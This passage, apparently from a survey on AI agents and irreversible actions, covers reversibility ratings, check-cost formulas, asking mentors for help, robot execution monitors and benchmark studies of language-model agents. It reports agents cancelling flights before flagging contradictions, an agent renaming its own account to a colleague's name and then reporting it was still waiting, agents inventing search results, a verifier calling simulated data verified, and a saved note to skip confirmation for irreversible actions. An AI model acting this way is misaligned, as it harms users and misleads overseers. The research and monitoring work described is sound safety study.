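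In an example from Canonaco and colleagues, each action costs a shopping agent 1 unit, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Taking an item out of the cart costs 1. Undoing an order costs at least 3, because the agent has to cancel it, find the item again and put it back in the cart. If the item has already shipped, the agent must return it instead of canceling, which raises the total to at least 12. The cost of undoing an order has no upper limit, because the item may sell out before the agent can put it back in the cart, and this could happen repeatedly. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking an action if the cost of undoing it has no acceptable upper limit.

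Actions in real software are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. The agent needs a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition, and restoring one can do damage. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

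Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that software agents use. They put 333 in the read-only class and 115 in the least reversible class, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 became stricter. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

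### Brave and cautious interpreters

An agent can avoid some dead ends by simulating the rest of its program before it acts. A Golog program leaves some choices open, and an interpreter settles them as the robot goes along. In a simulation, the interpreter can go back and change a choice before the robot takes a physical action, which it can't undo. De Giacomo and colleagues described two Golog interpreters, one that simulates the rest of the program first and one that doesn't.

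The brave interpreter picks any currently possible action that the program allows, and the robot carries it out. The cautious interpreter first simulates the rest of the program from the state that the action would produce. It commits to the action only if the program can still finish.

The tower-building program lets the robot spell "Paris" or "Rome", but there is no P block. A brave interpreter that tried "Paris" first would have the robot stack an I, an R and an A on an S, then get stuck for lack of a P without ever trying "Rome". A cautious interpreter would find in simulation that "Paris" is impossible and start on "Rome". The robot could take apart a tower of loose blocks, but if it had glued them together, trying "Paris" first would have ruined them.

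The cautious interpreter can't handle programs that need to sense during execution. Suppose a program has the robot read the label on a box, then use the elevator if the box is fragile and the stairs if it isn't. The simulation can't read the label, so it can't determine which branch the robot will take. The brave interpreter can run this program because it never looks ahead, but it may lead the robot into a dead end.

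De Giacomo and colleagues mention a possible solution, in which the interpreter verifies that the program finishes for every possible result of sensing. With ten yes-or-no observations, that can mean covering 1,024 combinations of results. The interpreter would also refuse to start the program if any combination, however unlikely, led to a dead end.

Even without sensing, the simulation is only as accurate as the world model. It can show that a board of the expected length is long enough for the remaining cuts, but the robot has to measure the board to find out whether it is that length.

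### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to measure first depends on six quantities. The example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the model is wrong and the action would go badly | 0.01 |
| s | Share of these errors that the check catches | 0.9 |
| L | Loss if the action goes badly | 100 |
| c | Cost of the check | 0.2 |
| f | Share of correct actions that the check stops | 0.05 |
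| w | Cost of stopping a correct action | 2 |

Without a check, the agent's expected loss is qL. With a check, it pays c every time, still loses q(1 − s)L on average to errors that the check misses, and loses (1 − q)fw to false stops. The check is worthwhile if

qL > c + q(1 − s)L + (1 − q)fw.

Subtracting q(1 − s)L from both sides gives the rule:

q s L > c + (1 − q) f w.

In the example, the left side is 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 2, or about 0.3, so the agent should check. If the loss were 10, the left side would be 0.09, and the agent should act without checking. The break-even loss is about 33.

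The rule accounts for reversibility through L, the loss that remains after the best available recovery. If the agent would notice an error in time, L for a reversible action is little more than the work of undoing it.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measures some of these quantities for a program that checks an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) before they run. The program checks that the syntax is valid, that the named tool exists, and that the tool accepts the options in the command. In a test of 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and rejected 10% of the valid ones, or 7% when it ignored one ambiguous type of option. Each check took about 2.5 milliseconds, so c is almost zero. If 1% of an agent's commands are invalid and the program rejects 7% of the valid ones, checking is worthwhile when running an invalid command does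 more than about seven times as much harm as stopping a valid one.

Checking only syntax and tool names caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Because f is zero and c is close to zero, these checks are worth running before almost every command. However, they would not stop a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

A designer can also build a check into the action. Althoubi tested several ways for an agent to specify a change to a file. When the agent gave line numbers and the file's lines had since shifted by one, the edit overwrote the wrong lines in 99.1% of cases without an error message. When the agent quoted the exact text to replace, the edit never changed the wrong part of the file. If the quoted text wasn't there, the edit failed and left the file unchanged, so the agent could try again.

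### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, offers a qualitative version of this reasoning in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. It recommends automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and either stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. It argues that the need for them depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible those actions are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do.

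Stakes are high if the agent handles financial data or affects someone's health, and low if it summarizes text. Transferring money, deleting records and sending messages count as irreversible, while anything the agent does in an isolated test environment is reversible. An agent has broad affordances if it chooses and combines its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions. Such an agent's failures are more likely to be subtle or to spread from one step to the next.

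In the rule, stakes and reversibility together determine L, while broader affordances tend to raise q and make errors harder to catch. No single factor justifies a check by itself. For example, the Partnership classes scheduling as low-stakes and sending messages as irreversible. A meeting invitation is therefore both, but few users would want to approve every one. The framework sets no numerical thresholds, but it acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people it alerts.

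The Partnership also recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps. Only the check before the action can prevent the loss from an irreversible bank transfer.

### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible for one action can be serious over a long run. If each action has a 0.001 chance of being fatal, the agent has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving 1,000 actions. A check that catches 90% of the fatal errors lowers the risk per action to 0.0001 and raises the chance of surviving 1,000 actions to about 90%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 actions is still only about 37%. To survive 1,000 actions with 99% probability, the agent would need a check that catches 99% of fatal errors.

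Checking every action also produces many false stops. At a false-stop rate of 5%, the agent would interrupt itself about 50 times in 1,000 actions. If the agent knew that all the danger came from 40 of those actions, it could check only those and get the same protection with about two false stops.

### Why trial and error cannot teach an agent about fatal actions

Agents often learn which actions are bad by trying them. This doesn't work for fatal actions, because the agent can't use what it learns from them.

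In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate the difficulty. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and it can't tell which is which. It can't undo its choice, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone regularly resets it to its starting state.

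The experience of surviving agents can also be misleading. If each action has a 0.001 chance of being fatal, 37% of agents survive 1,000 actions, and their records look the same as they would if the actions were safe.

An agent has to learn about fatal actions without taking them. It can practice in a simulator, study records of other agents' failures, follow rules written by its designer, or ask someone.

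### Learning which actions are reversible

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for estimating reversibility from recordings of an agent's behavior, without anyone labeling the actions. The method uses how consistently one event comes before another. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters. The intact glass on the table comes before the pieces on the floor in every recording. A rubber ball, however, bounces back up, so it appears on the table after being on the floor about as often as before.

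One method for detecting irreversible changes takes pairs of events that were close together in time, shuffles each pair, and trains a neural network to put them back in order. If the network assigns a very high probability to one event coming first, the method treats the change from that event to the other as irreversible.

An agent can use this estimate in two ways. It can subtract a penalty from the reward for an irreversible action, which discourages the action but still allows it. Or it can reject every action that seems irreversible and choose again. A test of the second method used a task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With a suitable rejection threshold, even an agent that chose its actions at random kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000.

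The penalty works better when some irreversible actions are necessary. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but roughly half of the levels require at least one. An agent with the penalty got stuck less often than one without it and solved nearly all the levels.

The order of events is an imperfect guide to reversibility. If a robot has always driven from A to B and never back, the network will learn that the trip is irreversible. The method also needs examples of irreversible events, which for fatal actions would have to come from a simulator or from other agents. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only events within a fixed time window and for using one threshold in all situations. It proposes an estimate of reversibility that the agent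 updates as it learns, and an operation that returns the agent to an earlier state after a misstep. This operation is available in a simulator, but a physical robot can't use it to undo a fall down the stairs.

### Asking for help before a possibly fatal step

An agent that can't tell whether an action is safe may be able to ask a person. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot-learning system that uses a reversibility classifier to decide when it needs human intervention.

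*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the problem mathematically. At each step, the agent either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's score is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, found by multiplying its chances at each step, as in the calculation with 1,000 actions.

Without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. Advice about one region then doesn't help in another, so the agent has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked.

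Stronger safety guarantees are possible if the mentor's behavior is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. These guarantees also assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent imitates the mentor and occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The random questions keep its mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. As the run gets longer, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

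That share may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation and the run has T steps, the guaranteed upper bound on the share shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)). To halve the bound, the run has to be 64 times as long when n is 1, and about four trillion times as long when n is 10. The theorem gives only a worst-case bound, and an agent may do much better in practice.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with irreversible changes, unlimited possible states and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its questions to the mentor become rare. Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

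### Language-model agents and irreversible actions

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents hold back when they should. It uses 263 automatically generated pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. The best of 17 models, none of which is among the newest, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that required only a report. In one case, seven models canceled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

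Newer models check more, but only if something prompts them to. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The action was irreversible, and in some versions two reservations matched the name. The table shows how often the agents acted without first asking which reservation the user meant.

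| What the search showed | 36 earlier models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both of two reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search gave a count of two, the newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) always opened the second reservation and never canceled either. When nothing pointed to a second one, they canceled the one they saw. Zhao and colleagues proved that no agent can do better by caution alone. If an agent's searches return the same results whether one record exists or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. In the rule, s is then zero, and the designer has to improve the search tool.

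Thirteen of the earlier models were also told that the action was reversible and given a tool to undo it. Models that had held back before acted more often. Twelve models acted when the search gave a count of two, but 11 of them mentioned the problem to the user in at most half of those runs. The undo tool is of little use if the user doesn't know there may be a mistake.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should look for evidence against an action. An agent that looks only for supporting evidence before splitting a dinner bill may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message from a guest who canceled. In the paper's method, BlackSwan, the agent predicts what an action should achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and then searches for evidence of each. A Qwen3.5 model completed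 58.4% of the harder tasks in the AppWorld benchmark without checks, 63.5% with a method that looks for supporting evidence, and 84.7% with BlackSwan.

BlackSwan lets an action go ahead if the agent can neither confirm nor rule out a suspicion. This is reasonable for most actions, since the agent can resolve some doubts only by acting. Before a fatal action, stopping to ask would be safer.

A strict gate can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocked every action from which it couldn't find an acceptable way to recover. On airline customer-service tasks, this raised the average score of a small Llama model from 0.29 to 0.47 but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.5-27B from 0.66 to 0.54. Across three kinds of task and six models, scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations. A stronger agent probably makes fewer errors for the gate to catch,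 while the gate still blocks correct actions. The scores measure completed tasks but not the harm that the gate prevented.

Asking a person for approval instead of blocking the action also has a drawback, because it interrupts the user. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and found that an agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times. With a simple rule that distinguished only between reading and writing, it would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. Users may respond by turning the checks off. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a file without asking, and the agent saves a note to skip confirmation in future, "even for irreversible actions".

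Occasionally the check itself is irreversible, as when a robot strikes its only match to see if it works. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested five language models on puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read becomes fixed, so reading the wrong record can rule out the change it needs to make. Four of the models read such a record in a quarter to three-quarters of their attempts. For three of these four, attaching a reminder to every record prevented most of these mistakes.

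## Limits on sensing and reasoning, and where the monitor sits

A check before a fatal action works only if the agent can sense the relevant fact and still has time to use the result. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge) gives the example of MYCIN, an early medical program that advised on infections. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not decide before then. A physician often has to decide sooner, based on early signs of bacterial growth.

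An agent's design limits what it can monitor. It may have no sensor for an important fact, or it may have to interrupt its work to use one. It may also reason so slowly that its conclusion is out of date by the time the agent reaches it.

### When the world changes during planning

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied slow thinking using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent moves tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every step. Later researchers repeated and extended the experiments.

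Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, tested an agent on a 20 by 20 grid with holes but no tiles. The agent scored 10 points for reaching a hole before it disappeared. Each hole lasted 240 to 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. They varied the rate of change, meaning the number of world ticks per agent step, from 1 to 80, and the planning time from 0 to 4 steps per plan. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting.

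When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the world's rate of change reached about 28. At that rate a hole lasts only 9 to 34 of the agent's steps, so a bold agent often walks toward a hole that has already disappeared. Schut and Wooldridge do not fully explain why the cautious agent did worse in slow worlds. Both agents chose the nearest hole whenever they planned, so the cautious one may have changed direction too readily.

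The cautious agent suffered most when each plan took 4 time steps to make. Suppose a hole is ten moves away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 time steps, while the cautious agent plans before every move and needs 50. At a rate of 28, no hole would last 50 time steps.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The agent had more to think about in this version of Tileworld because it had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and earned more points for tiles whose shapes matched the holes. On average, the most committed agent did at least as well as the least committed one at every rate. The t-statistic, which compares the difference between the agents with the variation between trials, was 1.1 at a rate of 1, 7.0 at 20 and 0.7 at 60.

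Pollack explains this rise and fall with two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has time to consider every option, so it gains little by ignoring some of them. As the world speeds up, unnecessary thinking wastes more opportunities, but so does ignoring new options. At the highest rates, both agents completed few of their tasks, so their results differed little.

Unlike Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent, Pollack's committed agent never fell behind. One probable reason is that thinking always took time in Pollack's experiment. Another is that Pollack's agent used "filtering", a milder form of commitment in which the agent ignores options that conflict with its plan unless one seems important enough to override it.

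### Deciding whether to think

An agent can also decide at each moment whether to reconsider. Russell and Wefald proposed treating deliberation as an action with its own value, so that the agent deliberates only if the expected improvement in what it does next outweighs the time lost. Suppose replanning takes as long as two steps and might reveal a hole four steps closer than the current one. Replanning is worthwhile if the chance of this is 60%, because it saves an average of 2.4 steps, but not if the chance is 30%, because it then saves only 1.2.

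Schut and Wooldridge built an adaptive agent on this principle. It estimates the distance to the nearest new hole by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since its last plan. If the average distance is 10 and four new holes have probably appeared, the estimate is 2.5, so the agent replans if the hole it is heading for is farther away than that.

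When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than the other two at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Its rule ignores planning time, which may be why it lost its clear lead. The agent even reconsidered sooner as planning became slower, because more holes appeared while it was planning.

### Storing a response for every state

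In 1987, Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which store a response for every state so that the agent doesn't have to reason during the task. As Fritz describes the method, the planner works backwards from the goal, adding actions that achieve unmet preconditions until no further action helps. This produces a decision tree in which the agent can immediately look up its next action whatever goes wrong, as long as the goal is still reachable.

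The difficulty is the size of the tree. Fritz points out that a universal plan is essentially the policy of an MDP, so in the worst case it too needs an entry for every state. Suppose a robot works in a building with ten rooms and ten doors, and has to keep track of five boxes. The robot can be in any of 10 rooms, the doors can be open or closed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the boxes can be distributed among the rooms in 10⁵ ways, which gives about a billion states. The number of states grows exponentially as features are added. Another door would double it, and another box would multiply it by ten.

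A universal plan can be much smaller if the same action is right in many states, but Wertheim and Brafman report that computing a complete policy in advance is often infeasible for robots. Many systems therefore choose one action at a time during execution, using planners whose answers improve with more computing time. These planners need less storage, but the world can again change while they run.

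Even a complete universal plan is of limited use if the agent can't tell which state it is in.

### Detecting effects that the robot cannot see

Suppose a robot waiter has to fetch a mug from a counter. In the planner's model, the robot is holding the mug after picking it up. A camera may not be able to confirm this reliably, but the gripper can detect whether its fingers have closed completely. If they haven't, something is between them.

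Konečný, Stock and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, put such knowledge into an execution model that is separate from the planner's model. It combines three kinds of knowledge:

- Causal knowledge links actions to their preconditions and effects. The robot must be at the counter to pick up the mug, and should be holding it as a result.
- Temporal knowledge specifies when these facts should begin and end. The robot should begin to hold the mug before the pickup action ends, and should still be holding it afterward.
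- Categorical knowledge specifies what kind of thing each object is, for example that two of the objects on the counter are mugs and the third is a vase.

The monitor records when each fact begins and ends and checks whether these times fit the model. The gripper signal lets it distinguish two failures.

| Gripper signal during the pickup | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Object detected and still there at the end | The robot is holding the mug |
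| No object detected | The mug slipped away at once and is still on the counter |
| Object detected, then lost before the end | The robot lifted the mug and dropped it |

If the monitor checked the gripper only at the end, it could not distinguish a failed grasp from a dropped mug. The difference matters for recovery, because the robot can try again if the mug is still on the counter but may have to search for a mug it has dropped.

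Categorical knowledge prevents a different failure, in which a standard planner chooses a particular mug in advance and someone takes it before the robot arrives. Konečný and colleagues' planner uses a placeholder that the robot fills with any mug it finds on the counter. Categorical knowledge can also confirm an effect indirectly. In an example they cite from earlier work, a robot that can't sense which room it is in looks for typical objects. A television suggests that it has reached the living room as planned, while a washing machine suggests that it is in the wrong room.

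These inferences can be wrong. The fingers would also stay apart if the robot had picked up the vase by mistake, so the monitor still depends on the camera to identify the object beforehand. Konečný and colleagues demonstrated their method in a simulator that identified every object correctly, and did not measure how many failures the method would catch on a real robot.

The designer must also decide how strict the timing should be. If an effect may appear at any time after an action, a delay never causes a false alarm, but the monitor can never conclude that the action has failed. With strict timing, the monitor catches more failures but may mistake a slow sensor for a failure. For example, "standing still" should become false when the robot starts to drive. If it doesn't, the motor may have failed, something may be blocking the robot, or the sensor may be late.

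### Sensing that interrupts the task

The waiter's plan also shows how the robot's body limits when it can look. While driving, the robot keeps its torso low for stability and its arms tucked in so that they don't block its sensors. At the counter it raises its torso for a better view, moves its arms into position and drives closer. It updates its list of the objects there only after these steps, so until then its information about the mugs comes from its last visit.

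For such a robot, the planner has to include any observation the monitor needs as an action and put the robot in a position to carry it out, so the monitor can't get an observation whenever one would be useful. Observing also takes time away from the task. The burden of sensing discussed earlier therefore includes everything the robot has to stop doing in order to look.

### Conditions inside each skill

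A designer can place checks inside each of the robot's skills, such as driving or grasping. Wertheim and Brafman describe planning models in which a skill has conditions that must hold at its start, throughout its execution and at its end. For grasping a box, the conditions might be that the box is within reach at the start, the robot's base stays still throughout, and the box is in the gripper at the end.

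Such checks can catch a failure as it happens and identify the skill that failed. But each skill checks only its own conditions. If someone takes the box while the robot is driving toward it, the driving skill's conditions still hold, so the robot detects the problem only when it arrives and the grasping skill starts. To react sooner, it would need a monitor that covers the whole plan and a way to find out that the box is gone.

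### General and specific monitors

Designers cannot foresee every fault, and a monitor general enough to detect unforeseen faults gives little information about what has happened. *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans* (Fernandez and Simmons, 1998) addressed this with a hierarchy of monitors, from general to specific, for an indoor mobile robot.

For example, a general monitor might raise an alarm if a trip takes twice as long as expected. It would catch a blocked corridor, a slipping wheel or a problem that nobody had thought of, but only after the robot had lost a lot of time. A more specific monitor could recognize the blocked corridor from a laser scan within a second, so the robot could respond by choosing another route, but it would miss the slipping wheel. With both monitors, the robot reacts quickly to familiar problems and eventually detects the others.

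Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, instead divide the work by type of failure. As described earlier, STAC detects erratic behavior and a vision-language model detects a lack of progress.

### Temporal-logic conditions on a helicopter

Some failures show only in the order or duration of events. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes monitoring for such failures on an unmanned Yamaha RMAX helicopter, whose missions were to find injured people after a disaster and deliver food and medical supplies to them.

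Temporal logic can express conditions that use terms such as "always", "until" and "within three seconds". The monitor checks a condition by progression, which means that after each new state it works out what must still happen for the condition to hold. Suppose a crate must be attached within three seconds of the pickup and then stay attached until delivery. If the crate isn't attached after one second, the remaining condition allows two more seconds to attach it. Once it is attached, the remaining condition is that it must stay attached until delivery. If it comes loose on the way, no future event can satisfy the condition, and the monitor reports a violation immediately. The monitor doesn't have to store the history of the flight, because the remaining condition contains everything it needs.

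This monitor is a separate subsystem. Other software turns streams of sensor data into descriptions of the current state, for example by converting video and thermal images into the positions of people on the ground. The helicopter's high-level reasoning and flight control run on different computers, so the helicopter can stay in the air even if the reasoning is slow or fails.

A monitor of this kind can cover conditions that last through several actions, which checks inside a single skill would miss. But it can test only facts that the sensor streams supply, and if a condition is strict, a single wrong reading can make the monitor report a violation. In the example, one false report that the crate had come loose would do this, so the designer might allow the condition to fail for up to a second.

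Doherty and colleagues' system can extract some of the conditions from the plan automatically. An earlier version, described in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008), used one description of the domain for both planning and monitoring. Konečný and colleagues kept the two models separate so that engineers could move the planner to another robot without rewriting it, and the planner would not have to reason about details such as finger positions. A shared description is easier to keep consistent, but a fact missing from it is missing from both the plan and the automatically extracted checks.

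### A process beside the controller

A monitor can also run as a separate process while the controller moves the robot. STRANDS's *The monitored navigation package* describes software that runs monitors in parallel with navigation. When a monitor outputs "invalid", navigation stops, and a recovery behavior can take over or the robot can ask a person for help. Because the checks are outside the controller, designers can add a monitor without changing the navigation code.

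The Collision Monitor in Nav2, a navigation system for mobile robots, is more independent still. It takes data directly from the sensors and doesn't use the planner's map or route, so it can prevent a collision caused by an error in either. If it detects an imminent collision within a zone around the robot, it slows or stops the robot. But it has no information about the task, so it would not react if the robot carried the wrong box to the wrong room. It also runs on an ordinary processor and, unlike certified safety hardware, can't guarantee a response within a fixed time.

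A monitor that is independent of the planner is still vulnerable to faulty sensors. If the two use the same laser scanner, neither will detect an obstacle that the scanner misses.

### Checks before, during and after an action

Qin and colleagues classify checks in current robot systems by when they take place, which affects what the checks can detect and report. The table applies this classification to a robot picking up a box.

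| Time of the check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pickup | The box is missing, or a person's hand is in the way | The box slips during the lift |
| During the pickup | The box begins to slip, perhaps in time to tighten the grip | An event that begins and ends between two checks |
| After the pickup | The gripper is empty, and the recording shows why | A problem with no visible or recorded sign |

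A check made before an action runs can accept the action, reject it or choose an alternative. LEASH, one of the systems in the survey, checks each proposed action or skill, then checks selected operations again just before they run. For example, it can let a skill begin but stop the gripper from opening at the wrong moment. In tests with GPT-6 Astra controlling a simulated robot, LEASH reduced the share of runs that caused harm from 11.23% to 0%.

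With LEASH, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose only from 78.99% to 80.80%. Out of 276 runs in each setting, LEASH had 31 fewer harmful runs but only five more safe successes. The number of runs that ended without either harm or success rose from 27 to 53. This is an improvement if the harm is serious, but the robot still needs another way to complete the task.

Checks during an action have to be quick, so they usually produce a simple signal to continue, adjust or stop. They can also miss brief events. DynaHarness therefore saves a completion signal as soon as it appears, so the scheduler can still use it at the next check. Another system reports "unknown" when it lacks evidence, which keeps the robot from treating a missing observation as a success.

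Checks after an action can use the whole recording. REFLECT, for example, summarizes what happened at the level of sensors, events and subgoals, and passes an explanation of the failure to a planner. The explanation comes too late to prevent that failure, and it helps only if the program that chooses the next action receives it and acts on it. Language-model agents often fail to do this.

Adding another observer helps only if it can detect what the controller has missed. Qin and colleagues describe a test in which real robots assembled toy planes, tractors and cars. An agent monitored the learned policy and took over when the policy stalled. In 100 attempts at each toy, the policy alone completed 84 planes, 71 tractors and 78 cars. With the agent's help, it completed 98, 97 and 97. Three of the eight attempts that still failed left a screw sticking out, although the policy and the agent had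 both accepted the step as finished. A sensor that measured the screw's depth might have caught these failures.

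## Why language-model agents see discrepancies and do not act on them

Many language-model agents already have the evidence of their error in the text they are working from, so a better sensor would not help them. They fail to use this evidence partly because of how they represent their world model.

### A log instead of a current state

A language-model agent usually has no record of the current state apart from its growing text log, which the model rereads before each action. Suppose line 5 of the log reads "the box is at A" and line 40 reads "the table at A is empty". A STRIPS planner deletes facts that its actions make false, but the log keeps both lines, so the model has to work out at every step which one is still true.

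*Belief-State Engine* points out that two logs can support the same conclusion about the world but lead the model to different actions because their wording or order differs. In the bowl task, suppose the robot reads its gripper sensor twice after one grasp and gets "holding" once and "empty" once. The readings cancel out, so the probability that it is holding the bowl is still 0.8, whichever came first. But a language model might carry the bowl after seeing the readings in one order and grasp again after seeing them in the other.

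### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, traces errors through 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly to answer questions. The errors typically began about 18% of the way through a run. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as a search result.

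In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. No agent mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before, for a total of 60 runs (88% of the 68). In one of these 60, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the error from the information the agents were using. The agents typically changed their plan and next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in a different form. Restoring the agents' own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would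 have repeated it after being restored.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents notice evidence and recover. The runs come from earlier systems, and 16 of them ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding program printed an answer that no agent had produced. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet compared a sample with human annotation. Existing human labels mark the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them.

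### Waiting 81 turns for a reply

The same paper describes another run, set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

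For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository, and the account still had the wrong name. Restoring the agent's own state would not have corrected the name, because the change was in the company's system.

The agent could have avoided this outcome by checking who had received the message, by noticing the evidence of its mistake in two of its observations, or, when no reply came, by revising its belief that Alex had the question. Each omission needs a different remedy, and other experiments help to tell them apart.

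### Not looking

An agent can keep using outdated information because it doesn't check it, even when checking would be easy. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database after someone has renamed its columns. The agent never checks the current structure, so it keeps using the old names.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including some newer ones, on tasks with a hidden rule. For each case, the agent chooses one of four responses, from mild to strong, and the rule determines which is best. The agent can make up test cases and see how well each response would do. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third begins to count in the opposite direction.

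Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, with 67 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, and GPT-6 Sol was second with 62. Six of the models did clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 27 points immediately after it and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level at the end.

When the agents had to run tests before every batch of cases, the average number of tests rose from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points. When the researchers instead left all past cases and results in the log, the score rose by 9.4 points. The agents could use good evidence when they had it, so they were probably choosing uninformative tests, although the researchers did not measure this directly.

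An agent can detect that a rule has changed by repeating a case from before the change and getting a different result. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one such case per task on average and scored 10 out of 100 for identifying what had changed. GPT-6 Sol repeated about seven and scored 48. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 but scored only 45, so an agent also has to interpret the results correctly.

### Not noticing

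An agent can also receive an observation without recognizing what it means for the task. In another example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a command fails because the agent lacks permission. The agent overlooks the error message and issues further commands that depend on the first one having worked.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overlook useful information by planting complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. In two benchmarks, the solution was in the agent's working folder as "solution.sh". In the third, the help text for the agent's tools stated that a certain command returned the complete solution. The table gives the range across three models that are no longer the newest, as shares of all runs.

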